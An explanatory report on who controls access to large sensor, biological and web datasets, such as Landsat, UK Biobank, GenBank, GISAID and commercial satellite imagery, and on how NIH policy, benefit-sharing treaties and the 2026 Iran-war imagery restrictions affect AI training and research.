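# Who controls access to large sensor, biological and web datasets, and what restricting it does to AI and research

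## What does it mean to control access to a large dataset?

Access to a dataset means being able to obtain a copy of it or run computations on it. AI developers and many scientists depend on a small number of very large datasets that they could not easily rebuild themselves, such as archives of satellite images, collections of human genomes and copies of the public web. The organisation that runs such a dataset can give it away, sell it, lend it on conditions or keep it closed. It rarely has sole control, because governments, copyright owners, funders and the people described in the records can also block access.

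### Three kinds of data

Sensor data are recordings that instruments make of the physical world. Landsat, a series of US satellites, has photographed the Earth's land surface since 1972, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) keeps the archive. By September 2025 it had grown to more than 13.8 petabytes, or 13.8 million gigabytes, according to USGS's *Landsat Celebrates Major Open Data Milestone* (2025). USGS's *Landsat Project Statistics* lists over 10 million scenes, with about three terabytes of new products arriving every day. The European Union's Copernicus programme has a larger archive, also free of charge, which offered 85 petabytes in March 2026, according to Clarijs's *CDSE AI Capabilities* (2026).

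Biological data describe living things: DNA sequences, protein structures, medical records. UK Biobank, a British database for health research, holds samples and information that half a million volunteers gave between 2006 and 2010, as Borfitz (2024), in *UK Biobank Pivoting to Platform-Only Model For Big Data Sharing*, recounts. Sequencing their whole genomes produced 27.5 petabytes, according to UK Biobank's *Genetic data* page. (The usual figure of 500,000 genomes rounds up a little. The journal article on the project bears the title *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants*.)

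Web data are copies of pages that people and companies have put online. The Common Crawl Foundation runs a crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, and publishes the copies. Its August 2026 crawl took two weeks and collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, or 360 tebibytes uncompressed (about 0.4 petabytes), according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026).

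A dataset's size in bytes is a poor guide to its importance. The plain text in that web archive compresses to under six tebibytes, less than a thousandth of the size of the UK Biobank genomes, but language models train mostly on text of this kind. Its small size also makes it by far the easiest of these datasets to copy and move.

### Why training needs the data in bulk

A machine-learning model is a very long formula full of adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, the weights are more or less random. A training program gives the model an example with something left out, such as a sentence without its next word, and the model predicts the missing part. The program measures the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and moves on to the next example. A large language model goes through trillions of words or word fragments this way. *Nonrivalry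 and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) likens the process to nonlinear regression. In its example, the algorithm for a self-driving car estimates many parameters that forecast what an expert driver would do, given readings from cameras, lidar and GPS. Once training ends, the weights are enough to run or copy the model without the original data.

Developers usually train AI models in two stages. They pretrain a model on a large, general dataset, then fine-tune it on a smaller, specialised one, which takes far less computing power. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes the most competitive systems as built on enormous volumes of text, images or genomic data and then adapted to a field. Refusing access to data can therefore hurt at either stage. Losing most of the web would damage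 pretraining, while a medical model may lack the few thousand well-labelled patient records it needs for fine-tuning.

Looking things up one at a time is not enough for either stage. UK Biobank lets anyone browse summary statistics on its participants for free, which is enough for a geneticist checking how common a particular variant is. A training program can learn very little from these statistics because they don't show which variants occur together in one person or which diseases that person went on to develop. It has to process the individual records, often more than once. A developer also can't ask for only the records that matter. According to the National Academies, it is difficult to determine which features of the training data cause a neural network's predictions, so picking out the important records beforehand is mostly guesswork.

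Researchers can have bulk access to a dataset without holding a copy of it, by running their training program where the data is stored. Much of the argument about secure platforms depends on how well this works.

### Where control acts, and by what means

Control can act when someone collects data, stores them, transfers them or uses them.

Refusal at collection is the most final form of control because the record never exists, as when a volunteer declines to give blood or a website blocks a crawler's requests. Landsat's operators at first photographed only selected areas and later moved to systematic coverage of all land, and no change in access policy can fill the gaps in the early years. Once data are stored, whoever runs the servers can delete, encrypt or disconnect them. On the web, this power is scattered. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*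 (2025) distinguishes the people who create data from the hosts who store them and the aggregators who assemble them into datasets. It notes that creators and hosts may not know their material is in a dataset, in which case they cannot object.

Transfer happens when someone else receives a copy of the data. Prices can restrict it, as bans do. Before 2008, the USGS charged for each Landsat scene, and the price was enough to shut out many researchers and small organisations. Control over use comes last and applies to people who already have access. For example, a hospital may let a university study its scans but forbid it to train a commercial model on them.

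As for the means, there are four, and they differ mainly in whom they bind.

- **Ownership or copyright** gives a holder the right to refuse people it has never dealt with. Copyright protects expression and not facts, so it covers a newspaper article much better than a string of DNA letters.
- **Contract** binds only those who sign. A data use agreement (UK Biobank's is a Material Transfer Agreement) states what a recipient may do with the data, and a stranger who later finds a leaked copy has signed nothing.
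- **Technical barriers** such as passwords, encryption or a system without a download button work on everyone, including people who would ignore a contract. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this kind of architecture as an instrument of governance on a par with written rules.
- **State law** binds everyone within reach of a government's courts, and can forbid a transfer that both sides want. US rules limit certain data transfers to six states, China and Russia among them.

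Governments can use the same authority to open up data. In 2003 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began requiring a data-sharing plan from researchers who asked for more than $500,000 in direct costs, and in 2007 it removed that threshold for studies that scan whole genomes for links to disease.

Holders normally combine several of these because legal controls are unreliable on their own. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that intellectual property rights, contracts and criminal law are society's main tools against unsanctioned copying, and that they work far from perfectly, especially across borders. The operator of a British database can sue a British university that breaks its agreement, but the agreement offers very little protection against an anonymous seller abroad. Not offering the data for download is a better safeguard in that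 case.

### How data differ from chips

Many people can use the same data at once without using them up. Economists call such goods non-rival. If one laboratory trains a model on the Landsat archive, the next laboratory finds it undiminished, which is not true of a kilogram of rice. Jones and Tonetti build a model of an economy around this property. Slightly simplified, the data that one firm can use are

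D = a·x·Y + (1 − a)·z·N·Y

where Y is the data that its own customers generate, N the number of firms, x the share of its own data that it may use, z the share of other firms' data that it may use, and a the weight of its own data relative to everyone else's. Firms have to divide workers among themselves. They do not have to divide data, which is why N multiplies the second term. If every firm refuses to share, z is zero and that term vanishes, no matter how many firms there are. Jones and Tonetti conclude that refusal can be very costly to society and still pay for the individual firm, which fears that a rival will use its data to displace it.

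This is a theoretical result based on assumed parameters. Jones and Tonetti also cite a paper by Farboodi and Veldkamp, which they consider complementary to their own. In that paper, the returns to data are bounded, so more data eventually add little. Jones and Tonetti say only that they suspect their main results would still hold under that assumption.

Once someone has copied a dataset, whoever controls it can rarely get the copy back. By July 2025 users had downloaded 200,000 terabytes of Landsat products, about fourteen times the size of the archive. Many of those downloads must repeat one another, so they don't amount to fourteen complete copies, but the USGS could not get them back if it closed the archive.

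Computer chips are the natural comparison because governments already restrict them to influence who can build advanced AI. A chip is a physical object, and two people cannot fully use the same one at the same time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists the features that make chips easy to govern. An AI supercomputer contains tens of thousands of them, consumes up to dozens of megawatts and sits in a building that is often visible in satellite images. Officials can count the chips, and one manufacturer makes the large majority of the most advanced ones. Data can be copied, so an intruder who has copied a database keeps the copy even after the owner throws them out, whereas an intruder in a chip cluster loses the use of the chips.

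Jones and Tonetti argue that data may be easier to guard than ideas, especially when the dataset is large. They note that the principles of machine learning are public, while each carmaker keeps its driving data to itself. Large datasets also take longer to steal. Over a line running continuously at 10 gigabits per second, copying 27.5 petabytes of UK Biobank genomes would take about 255 days, while copying the text of Common Crawl's August archive would take an hour and a half. A thief would not need all 27.5 petabytes, however, because files that record only where each genome differs from a reference are much smaller. The difficulty of recalling data is a strong argument that data cannot be controlled once they have circulated, but a much weaker one for data that have never left their holder.

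Model weights are like data in this respect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes them as excludable until leaked, meaning that the owner can prevent others from using them only until a copy leaks.

### From open data to refusal

An organisation can share data without opening them to everyone, and US biomedical programmes do this in several ways. The NIH's Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) requires a scientist to submit a request, which a committee of federal employees judges. All of Us, an NIH programme that collects health and genetic data from volunteers, checks the person more than the project. The scientist's institution signs an agreement, and the scientist takes courses, passes an examination and accepts a code of conduct. Each study then needs a public description but no new approval. The less sensitive records are in a Registered Tier, and whole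 genomes are in a stricter Controlled Tier.

| Level | What a user has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open data | Download; at most, create an account | Landsat, Common Crawl |
| Registration | Prove identity and accept rules | All of Us, Registered Tier |
| Controlled access | Apply with a stated purpose and win approval | dbGaP |
| Secure research platform | Win approval, then work inside the holder's computing system | UK Biobank |
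| Refusal | Nothing will help | Carmakers' private driving data; classified records |

How hard it is to get approval and where the data may go are separate choices, so real arrangements do not fit neatly into one level of access. All of Us approves users fairly easily, but even registered users must analyse individual records inside its own computing system. dbGaP vets every request, including a second one from the same scientist, but the NIH built no computing system for it, so the analysis happens elsewhere. For training a model, where the data may go often matters more than how hard it is to get approval.

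### One genome, from blood sample to model

Suppose a woman in Leeds gives a blood sample to UK Biobank in 2008. She could have refused, and her genome would then be missing from the dataset. The sample stays in storage for about ten years because sequencing whole genomes at this scale needs money. The UK government's research agency, the Wellcome Trust and four drug companies (Amgen, AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline and Johnson & Johnson) pay for most of the work, and any of them could have declined. Decode Genetics and the Wellcome Sanger Institute do the sequencing on machines from one supplier, Illumina, so a laboratory or the supplier could also have stopped the work.

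The drug companies then lead the processing that merges her genome with the others into one dataset. The dataset goes onto UK Biobank's Research Analysis Platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud servers in London with software from DNAnexus, according to UKRI's *World's largest genetic project unveils incredible new data*. UK Biobank decides who may use the platform, but Amazon or DNAnexus could interrupt the service, and Parliament could change the law that applies to it.

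Years later, a developer at a foreign university wants to train a model that predicts heart disease. She registers with UK Biobank, applies for approval and signs up to the platform. UK Biobank can turn her down, her university can refuse to sign the agreement, and either government can prohibit the arrangement. If they all consent, her program runs on the platform, and the record from Leeds, one of 490,640 examples, changes the model's weights very slightly.

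The developer has now trained a model on someone else's computer and wants to export it. All of Us would not allow this. The National Academies report that researchers may build a model in its workbench but may not remove it, because the programme fears losing control of the data. A platform with looser rules might inspect the weights and then release them. The developer could then decide whether to keep the model private, offer it through a website or publish the weights. If she published them, nobody earlier in the chain could stop their use. If the woman in Leeds withdrew her consent at that point, UK Biobank could delete her record, but the record would still have a small influence on the weights. The only sure way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without her data.

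## Who holds the main biological datasets?

Who controls a biological record depends mostly on whether it comes from a human being and on who paid to produce it. A charity that collects blood from volunteers may vet everyone who wants to use it. If a consumer testing firm goes bankrupt, its customers' DNA data can be auctioned with its other assets. When a microbiologist sequences bacteria, the result will probably be on a public server for anyone to copy.

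| Dataset | Holder | Size | Access | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBank and its partners | Public institutes in the US, Europe and Japan | Over 64 trillion DNA letters in GenBank alone | Open data | Unrestricted |
| Protein Data Bank | Worldwide Protein Data Bank partnership | Over 260,000 structures | Open data | Unrestricted |
| GISAID | A non-profit association based in Munich | Over 15 million coronavirus genomes, plus influenza and others | Registration; no passing on | Possible for registered users, who may not publish the training data |
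| UK Biobank | A British charity | 500,000 people | Approved researchers, on its platform | Yes, for approved health research |
| dbGaP | NIH | Hundreds of datasets | Controlled access, project by project | Within an approved project; limits on sharing generative models |
| All of Us | NIH | 747,000 people, 535,000 genomes | Approved people, on its workbench | Inside the workbench; as of early 2025, models could not leave |
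| China National GeneBank | BGI, a genomics group in Shenzhen | Sequence data and millions of physical samples | Varies by dataset; Chinese law restricts foreign access to human data | Varies by dataset |
| 23andMe | TTAM Research Institute, a US non-profit | About 15 million customers at its sale in 2025 | By agreement with the owner | Owner decides, within customers' consent |
| Cambridge Structural Database | Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre | 1.4 million crystal structures | Subscription; single structures free | No free bulk copy |
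| Recursion | A US drug-discovery company | Over 50 petabytes, by its own count | Closed, apart from partnerships and some released samples | Mainly its own models |

Each holder reports size in its own unit, so the rows can't be ranked by size. Few of these holders wrote their terms with AI in mind. "Unrestricted" means only that the holder sets no conditions on any use.

### Why sequences and protein structures are open

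The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven protein structures, which scientists had worked out by firing X-rays at crystals. It now has more than 260,000, according to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*. *RCSB PDB web portal RCSB.org for biotechnology research* reports that about 60,000 structural biologists contributed them. Scientists had an incentive to keep their coordinates private, because a structure could take years to solve and they could get several more papers out of it if they didn't share it. Journals did much to change this by making deposit a condition of publication.

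DNA sequences are also openly shared. GenBank, the European Nucleotide Archive and the DNA Data Bank of Japan exchange their records, and since the early 1980s they have issued accession numbers, which authors can show to journals as proof of deposit. Their shared policy of free and unrestricted access dates from 2002, according to *The International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration*. Funders also pushed for open access. In 1996 the leaders of the publicly funded Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed to post new sequence data within 24 hours, partly to keep it out of private hands.

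Keeping a dataset open also takes money. The Protein Data Bank has had continuous public funding since it was founded. The Cambridge Structural Database, which covers smaller molecules, lost its public funding and now charges subscribers. *Crystallography in Open Science and its open educational resources* notes that anyone can download individual structures from it, but not the whole collection. The Cambridge database contains more than five times as many structures as the Protein Data Bank, and developers can't train on them in bulk without an agreement.

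The Protein Data Bank, by contrast, publishes everything under the CC0 licence, as *RCSB protein data Bank* explains. CC0 waives all the holder's rights, so the archive could not add a clause about AI to copies already in circulation. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its program for predicting a protein's shape, on about 200,000 of these structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026). The work won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Liang and Zardecki (2025), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, write that the prize-winning research "depended critically" on open access to the archive. They work for the archive and have an interest in saying so, but it is hard to see where else DeepMind could have found the structures.

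GenBank, run by the NIH's National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), is much larger and is growing quickly. The parts of its October 2026 release listed in NCBI's *Introducing the dbGaP Study Registration System* add up to more than 64 trillion DNA letters. (The total printed there, 60.07 trillion, is smaller than that sum and matches the August figure, so it was probably not updated.) The partnership no longer holds the only copy. GenBase, a Chinese database that opened in 2023, had taken in about 270 million nucleotide sequences from GenBank by April 2024, compared with 68,251 from its own submitters, according to *GenBase*. If the US government closed GenBank now, China would lose access to new records but to very few old ones.

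Even open data can be expensive to use. NIH's archive of raw sequencing reads exceeds 50 petabytes and is stored in the cloud, where users can rent computers to analyse it. The National Academies note that anyone may analyse the data if they can pay for the computing.

### Why human genomes are not

The Human Genome Project published human DNA openly, but the DNA came from a small number of anonymous donors and had no medical records attached. Medical genetics needs DNA from thousands of people whose diseases are known. A woman who joined a diabetes study in the 1990s agreed to diabetes research, and may never have considered whether a stranger could use her genome for something else. She can't change her genome, and it reveals a good deal about her relatives.

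At first, NIH assumed that it could safely publish summaries, such as the share of patients who carry each genetic variant. In 2008 a team led by the geneticist Nils Homer showed that even these could betray a person's presence in a study. For each variant j, the team calculated

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

where Y is the person's own value for that variant (0, ½ or 1, depending on how many copies they carry), P its frequency in the general population and M its frequency in the study. D is positive when the person resembles the study group more closely than the population. A single variant tells almost nothing, but the average over many thousands of them separates participants from outsiders quite well. The attacker needs the target's genome to begin with, so the method reveals membership and not DNA. That still matters if everyone in the study has schizophrenia. NIH took such summaries off the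 open web within months, and put most of them back ten years later after deciding that the risk was usually low.

A second demonstration went further, showing that removing names from a genome was not enough to make it anonymous. In 2013 researchers matched markers on the Y chromosome with genealogy websites to infer surnames, then used ages and home states to trace nearly 50 people whose genomes were on public servers.

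The main American system for controlling access to human genetic data was dbGaP. Not all researchers liked it. The National Academies report that its all-federal committee left out the universities and companies that had contributed data. In 2014, NIH extended the rules from scans of common variants to whole genomes. These policies dealt with human privacy and hardly at all with biosafety, which helps explain why bacterial and viral sequences stayed open. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, points out that US rules on the most dangerous pathogens govern who may possess the organisms. Many of these pathogens' sequences are in GenBank, a public database. The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would restrict access to some pathogen data.

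Volunteers' consent does not always give researchers access to their data. UK Biobank's volunteers agreed more than 15 years ago to share their health records, but researchers had no central way to use family doctors' records in England because each practice was legally responsible for its own. In February 2026 the government approved access and moved the liability to the national health service, according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026). Researchers would still have to wait for the health department to approve the security of UK Biobank's platform, a sensible condition for a database that has suffered a breach. In July the government issued guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), on how publicly funded holders should decide who gets access, including applicants from abroad.

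### GISAID's terms

GISAID began in 2008 as a compromise over sharing influenza data. Indonesia had stopped sending bird-flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) after learning that a foreign company was developing a vaccine from one of its strains. Laboratories in other countries similarly worried that if they published a sequence straight away, a better-equipped group could analyse it and publish first.

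Anyone can download sequences from GenBank anonymously and with no obligation to the contributor. GISAID users must register, prove their identity and accept an agreement. It requires them to credit the laboratories that collected and sequenced the virus, try to collaborate with them, and not share the sequences with anyone outside the system. Contributors keep their rights in the data. These terms seem to have worked as intended, since laboratories that distrusted open databases sent GISAID millions of coronavirus genomes during the pandemic.

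GISAID's restrictions affect people who want to combine or republish data. A scientist can publish a family tree of the virus but not the sequences behind it, so a reader who wants to check the tree needs an account. Similarly, a developer who trains a model on GISAID data can't publish the training set. In January 2021 hundreds of scientists signed an open letter asking colleagues to put coronavirus genomes in the open databases as well. Others, many of them in poorer countries, defended GISAID as the only system that protected their credit.

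A worse dispute followed in March 2023, over genetic data that Chinese scientists had uploaded to GISAID from the Huanan market in Wuhan, where many of the first known Covid patients had worked or shopped. Researchers in other countries downloaded the files and found raccoon-dog DNA in samples that also contained the virus. GISAID then hid the files at the submitters' request. It accused the foreign researchers of breaking its terms and briefly suspended their access. The researchers denied this and said they had tried to work with the Chinese team. GISAID, a private association, was judging a dispute in which it was a party, over data relevant to the pandemic's origin. An open database can't suspend users' access, because it doesn't require accounts.

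### NIH's proposed Controlled-Access Data Policy

US policy on human data may soon become much stricter. In December NIH (2025) proposed a single rule for all the human research it funds. NIH had already barred institutions in countries of concern from its controlled-access repositories. The draft would decide which data have to be in such repositories in the first place, and it names eleven types:

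- genomic, epigenomic, transcriptomic and proteomic data, meaning large-scale measurements of DNA, of chemical marks on it, of gene activity and of proteins;
- personal health data, individual records from clinical trials, and images of the face or head;
- personal identifiers, biometric identifiers, financial data, and locations accurate to within 1,000 metres.

Researchers could share these openly only if participants have explicitly agreed to open sharing and the institution has confirmed that the risk is very low, or if a federal law or international agreement requires or authorises it. Otherwise, they would need to use a repository that reviews requests in advance, checks identities, restricts sharing with countries of concern and meets a demanding federal security standard or its equivalent. Registration like GISAID's would not be enough. Researchers could leave data they have already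 shared where they are, although NIH wants institutions to assess the risk.

NIH would also revise its 2014 genomic policy to cover only human data and apply to any study with genomes from 100 or more people. An imputation server fills in the gaps in a partial genome by comparing it with a panel of complete ones, so outsiders can benefit from controlled data without seeing it. Approved users currently may not build their own imputation servers, but NIH has asked whether to allow this if they guard against attacks and a federal agency funds or runs the server. Trained AI models raise a similar question, and in 2025 NIH told approved users not to share generative models trained on controlled genomes with people who lack approval.

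Most published reactions from researchers have been hostile. The association of US medical schools, AAMC (2026), argues that the eleven types cover almost all research on humans, and that the number of participants is a poor measure of risk. It adds that poorer institutions might have to stop studies they could not afford to secure. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH’s proposed human-data access policy* (2026), a consortium that studies adolescent brains, and would bear some of the cost, estimates it at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars per institution. The neuroscientists are more persuasive on risk. They remove faces from brain scans before sharing them, and a recent simulation found that matching such scans to people is harder than earlier work had suggested. This is a good argument for exempting those scans, but it doesn't apply to genomes.

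Supporters of controls do not necessarily want the version in NIH's draft. The medical informatics association AMIA (2026) asks for rules based more on risk than on data type, and for explicit support for AI development inside controlled systems. Judd, who wants a managed-access system for federal biological data, gives the best reason to worry about harmless-looking records, which is that combining them can identify people whom no single dataset would reveal. Yet his scheme would leave de-identified research datasets broadly accessible under a basic agreement and reserve strict controls for a small remainder. NIH's draft would control many of those de-identified datasets.

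Comments closed on 18 March 2026. In April, NIH released its *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026), which appears to be the latest public step. NIH does not appear to have issued a final policy, so the draft is not yet binding.

### Private collections

These deposit rules don't cover data that companies pay for themselves. The National Academies note that private funders don't have to submit anything to a national repository. Mondaq's *NIH’s “All Of Us” Milestone* describes the result in drug research, where firms withhold their datasets from universities because they fear losing intellectual property.

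23andMe shows how easily such a collection can change hands. The firm sold DNA tests to the public, and most customers agreed to let it use their data for research. In 2018 the drug company GSK invested $300 million in 23andMe and became its exclusive drug discovery partner for four years. In March 2025 23andMe filed for bankruptcy with the data of about 15 million people. The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a $256 million bid. The sale then reopened, and TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won with $305 million. More than two dozen states sued, arguing that each customer had to consent to the transfer. The judge approved the sale in June, and it closed in July.

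The federal health-privacy law covers hospitals and insurers but generally not consumer testing firms, so customers had to rely on state laws and 23andMe's privacy policy. TTAM promised to follow that policy and to let people delete their data, but this doesn't cover what partners have already learned from the data.

Drug companies can also pay for early access. The four that helped fund UK Biobank's whole-genome sequencing received nine months of exclusive use before other approved researchers could see the results. That is long enough to find a promising drug target and file a patent, but short compared with the decade the samples had gone unsequenced, and the wait would probably have been longer without the companies' money. This arrangement looks much better for the public than the GSK deal, because the data eventually became available to everyone UK Biobank approves.

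Other firms produce data to train their own models. Recursion uses robots to disturb cells with drugs or gene edits, then photographs the results. Public archives have little comparable data because scientists filled them with the by-products of separate projects, in many different formats. Drug companies also have thousands of unpublished structures of proteins bound to candidate drugs, the kind of example that public models lack. Several of these companies, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, have begun to train a shared model without pooling their structures. Each company trains the model on its own servers and returns the changed weights. The structures and, for the most part, the improved model stay private.

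### What source countries are owed

Many of the organisms in these databases come from countries that have earned nothing from them. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity gives states sovereign rights over their genetic resources. Under its Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, a company that wants a plant or microbe needs the country's consent and a contract on sharing the benefits. But the protocol deals with physical samples. Once someone has put the organism's DNA sequence in GenBank, a company can download it and make the gene in a laboratory without contacting the country.

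Source countries call this a loophole. Many scientists reply that a separate contract for each sequence would make databases useless, because a single analysis may draw on millions of records from a hundred countries. The parties to the convention accepted much of that argument. In November 2024, at a conference in Cali, Colombia, they agreed to keep sequences open and collect payment separately, through the Cali Fund. Large companies in industries that depend on sequences, such as drugs, cosmetics and plant breeding, should pay 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue into the fund. At least half of the money is meant for indigenous peoples and local communities.

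The parties to the UN biodiversity convention agreed only that companies "should" pay into the Cali Fund, so payment is voluntary unless a national government makes it compulsory. The fund opened in February 2025, and its first contribution, late that year, was $1,000 from a start-up called TierraViva AI. The parties meet again in Yerevan in October 2026. Some firms prefer to make their own arrangements. Basecamp Research, a London company that trains models on DNA it collects around the world, signs agreements with source countries and promises them royalties. Those countries therefore have a better claim to payment than the ones whose sequences are in GenBank. But the public has no access to Basecamp's data, which the company says includes almost 10 billion new protein sequences.

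For pathogens, the equivalent bargain is an annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement. Countries would quickly share samples and sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO, at least half of that as a donation. The World Health Assembly adopted the agreement in May 2025 but left the details to the annex, with a target date of May 2026. The agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly adopts the annex. In early 2026 negotiators were still divided over whether people who download sequences should have to register and accept terms, as GISAID requires but GenBank does not. Many developing countries wanted this because terms can't be enforced against anonymous users. The United States, which runs GenBank, has never ratified the biodiversity convention and left the WHO in January 2026,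 so neither bargain binds it.

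## Who can withhold satellite, ocean and vehicle data?

Satellites and ocean buoys can record people without their consent, so those people have much less say over the data than UK Biobank's volunteers have over theirs. Whoever owns the instrument normally decides who gets the data. The main exception is for defence. Armed forces have gained influence over several of these data streams, sometimes by law and sometimes by request, because a camera that can find a flooded village can also find an air base.

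| Data stream | Who runs it | Usual access | Who else can restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat | USGS and NASA | Open data | Congress and the White House, through the budget |
| Copernicus satellites | The EU, with the European Space Agency and others | Open data | The EU, on security grounds |
| Detailed commercial images | Planet, Vantor, Airbus and others | Paid licence | The operator's home government; large customers |
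| Weather observations | National weather agencies and their joint bodies | Mostly open data | Defence ministries that own some of the satellites |
| Argo ocean floats | Research bodies in about 30 countries | Open data | Coastal states, for floats in their waters |
| Cabled underwater microphones | US and Canadian research institutions | Open data after screening | Navies |
| Nuclear-test monitoring stations | A treaty organisation in Vienna | Member states; some researchers under contract | Member states |
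| Driving data | Car makers and robotaxi firms | Closed, apart from samples | Privacy regulators; drivers who decline to share |

The free images from Landsat and Copernicus are coarse. A standard Landsat pixel covers a square 30 metres across, larger than most houses. Pixels from Vantor's best satellites are about 30 centimetres across, so about 10,000 of them fit into one Landsat pixel. Researchers can track forest loss with the free images, but they usually need a commercial supplier to see which building a missile hit.

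Public ownership doesn't guarantee that a data stream will continue. The Trump administration has defunded the next Landsat mission and told NASA to study whether commercial providers could take over, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). In June 2025, NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, announced that the Defense Department would stop sharing microwave readings from its older weather satellites. Forecasters use these readings to see inside hurricanes at night. The stated reason was a cybersecurity risk. After protests, the department agreed to continue until the sensors failed or the programme ended, which it expected to happen in September 2026.

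### How the United States licenses private satellites

A US company needs a licence from NOAA, part of the Commerce Department, to operate a private Earth-imaging satellite, and so does a foreign company that operates one from US soil. Government satellites such as Landsat don't need a licence, and neither do cameras used only to inspect the spacecraft carrying them.

The applicant describes what the satellite can record. NOAA consults other departments, chiefly Defense and State, and the government has 60 days to decide once the application is complete. Under a rule from 2020, the conditions depend on who else can supply similar data:

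- Tier 1 is for satellites whose data are substantially the same as what unlicensed sources, mostly foreign companies, already offer. These satellites face few conditions.
- Tier 2 is for data that only other US licensees can match. The operator must also obey government orders to limit its service temporarily.
- Tier 3 is for data that nobody else offers. Here the government can add temporary conditions to the licence, such as a limit on resolution, which normally expire within three years.

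A satellite can move to a lower tier when competitors offer comparable images. The reasoning is that banning a US company from selling an image does little good if a French or Chinese company will sell the same one.

The US government can limit what licensed satellite operators collect or distribute, a power known as shutter control. The Commerce Department issues the order, called a limited-operations directive, which the Defense Department can request for national security and the State Department for foreign policy or treaty obligations. The order should cover the smallest area and shortest period necessary, and officials are supposed to consider milder measures, such as a delay, before a ban. An operator that disobeys risks fines and the loss of its licence. It would also have difficulty invoking press freedom because, as CJR explains, the order applies to a licensed company, not a news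 publisher.

According to CJR, the government has never formally used this power. Instead, at the start of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, it bought exclusive rights to the images from Ikonos, then the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in detail. KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking site, calls this "buy-to-deny". The tactic would be much harder to use today because so many companies sell detailed images.

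The government can also ask companies to withhold data voluntarily. Officials don't have to keep these requests narrow or brief, and they can make them about Tier 1 satellites, which are exempt from directives. A company can refuse without breaking its licence, but it may be reluctant to when the government is its best customer. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Рудич (2026) in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта*, some operators get as much as 59% of their revenue from US defence and intelligence.

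The Kyl-Bingaman amendment of 1996 sets a special limit on satellite images of Israel and the Palestinian territories. US operators may not sell images of them that are more detailed than those available from commercial sources elsewhere. For over twenty years NOAA set the limit at two metres per pixel, although Airbus had been selling half-metre images for much of that time. In 2020 NOAA lowered it to 0.4 metres, which allows 25 times as many pixels for the same area. KeepTrack reports that twelve companies in eight countries were by then offering better resolution than the old limit. The amendment was meant to follow the foreign market but lagged years behind it, so archaeologists and human-rights groups who relied on US suppliers had to work with blurred images.

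### The Iran war restrictions of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by striking Israel and US bases in the Gulf. Journalists could not get into most of the sites, so they depended heavily on satellite images. Many of these came from Planet Labs, a San Francisco company with more than two hundred satellites that photograph most of the Earth's land about once a day.

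On 6 March, Planet told customers they would have to wait 96 hours for new images of the Gulf states and adjacent conflict zones. Customers normally get images almost at once, according to AFP's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026). This first delay did not apply to Iran.

The following week, Planet lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Reuters dates the notice to 9 March (Bryan-Low and Roulette, 2026), while CJR gives 11 March.

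On 4 April, Planet announced that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, saying that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so voluntarily. The policy applied to images from 9 March onwards, and Planet expected to keep it until the conflict ended (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). It would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Under the 14-day rule, customers should already have had images taken up to about 21 March, so the backdating seems to have cut off access to part of the archive as well as stopping new releases.

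Vantor, the other large US supplier, had also put controls on images of parts of the Middle East, including limits on who could order new images or buy old ones. But it told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, and *'It probably will start a precedent'* (Gohd, 2026) quotes its statement that the controls did not follow "a specific U.S. government request". This is hard to reconcile with Planet's claim that the government had asked every provider. Officials may have seen no need to ask Vantor, which already had a wartime policy and, according to AFP, never released images of US or allied bases. The Pentagon declined to comment.

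Planet's stated reason was that an enemy could use its images to attack allied soldiers and civilians. In principle, Iran could use an image to find parked aircraft or to learn that a missile had missed. However, CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any US company, and Iran had other sources. It had acquired a Chinese-built satellite in 2024, and several news outlets reported that it was getting images from China and targeting data from Russia.

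Critics objected more to the indefinite ban than to the delay. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem." That is broadly right for ships and aircraft, which move, but less so for a radar station, since a two-week-old image would still show whether an attack had destroyed it. So there is a security case for a longer delay near bases, but a much weaker one for the rest of a region that covers several countries.

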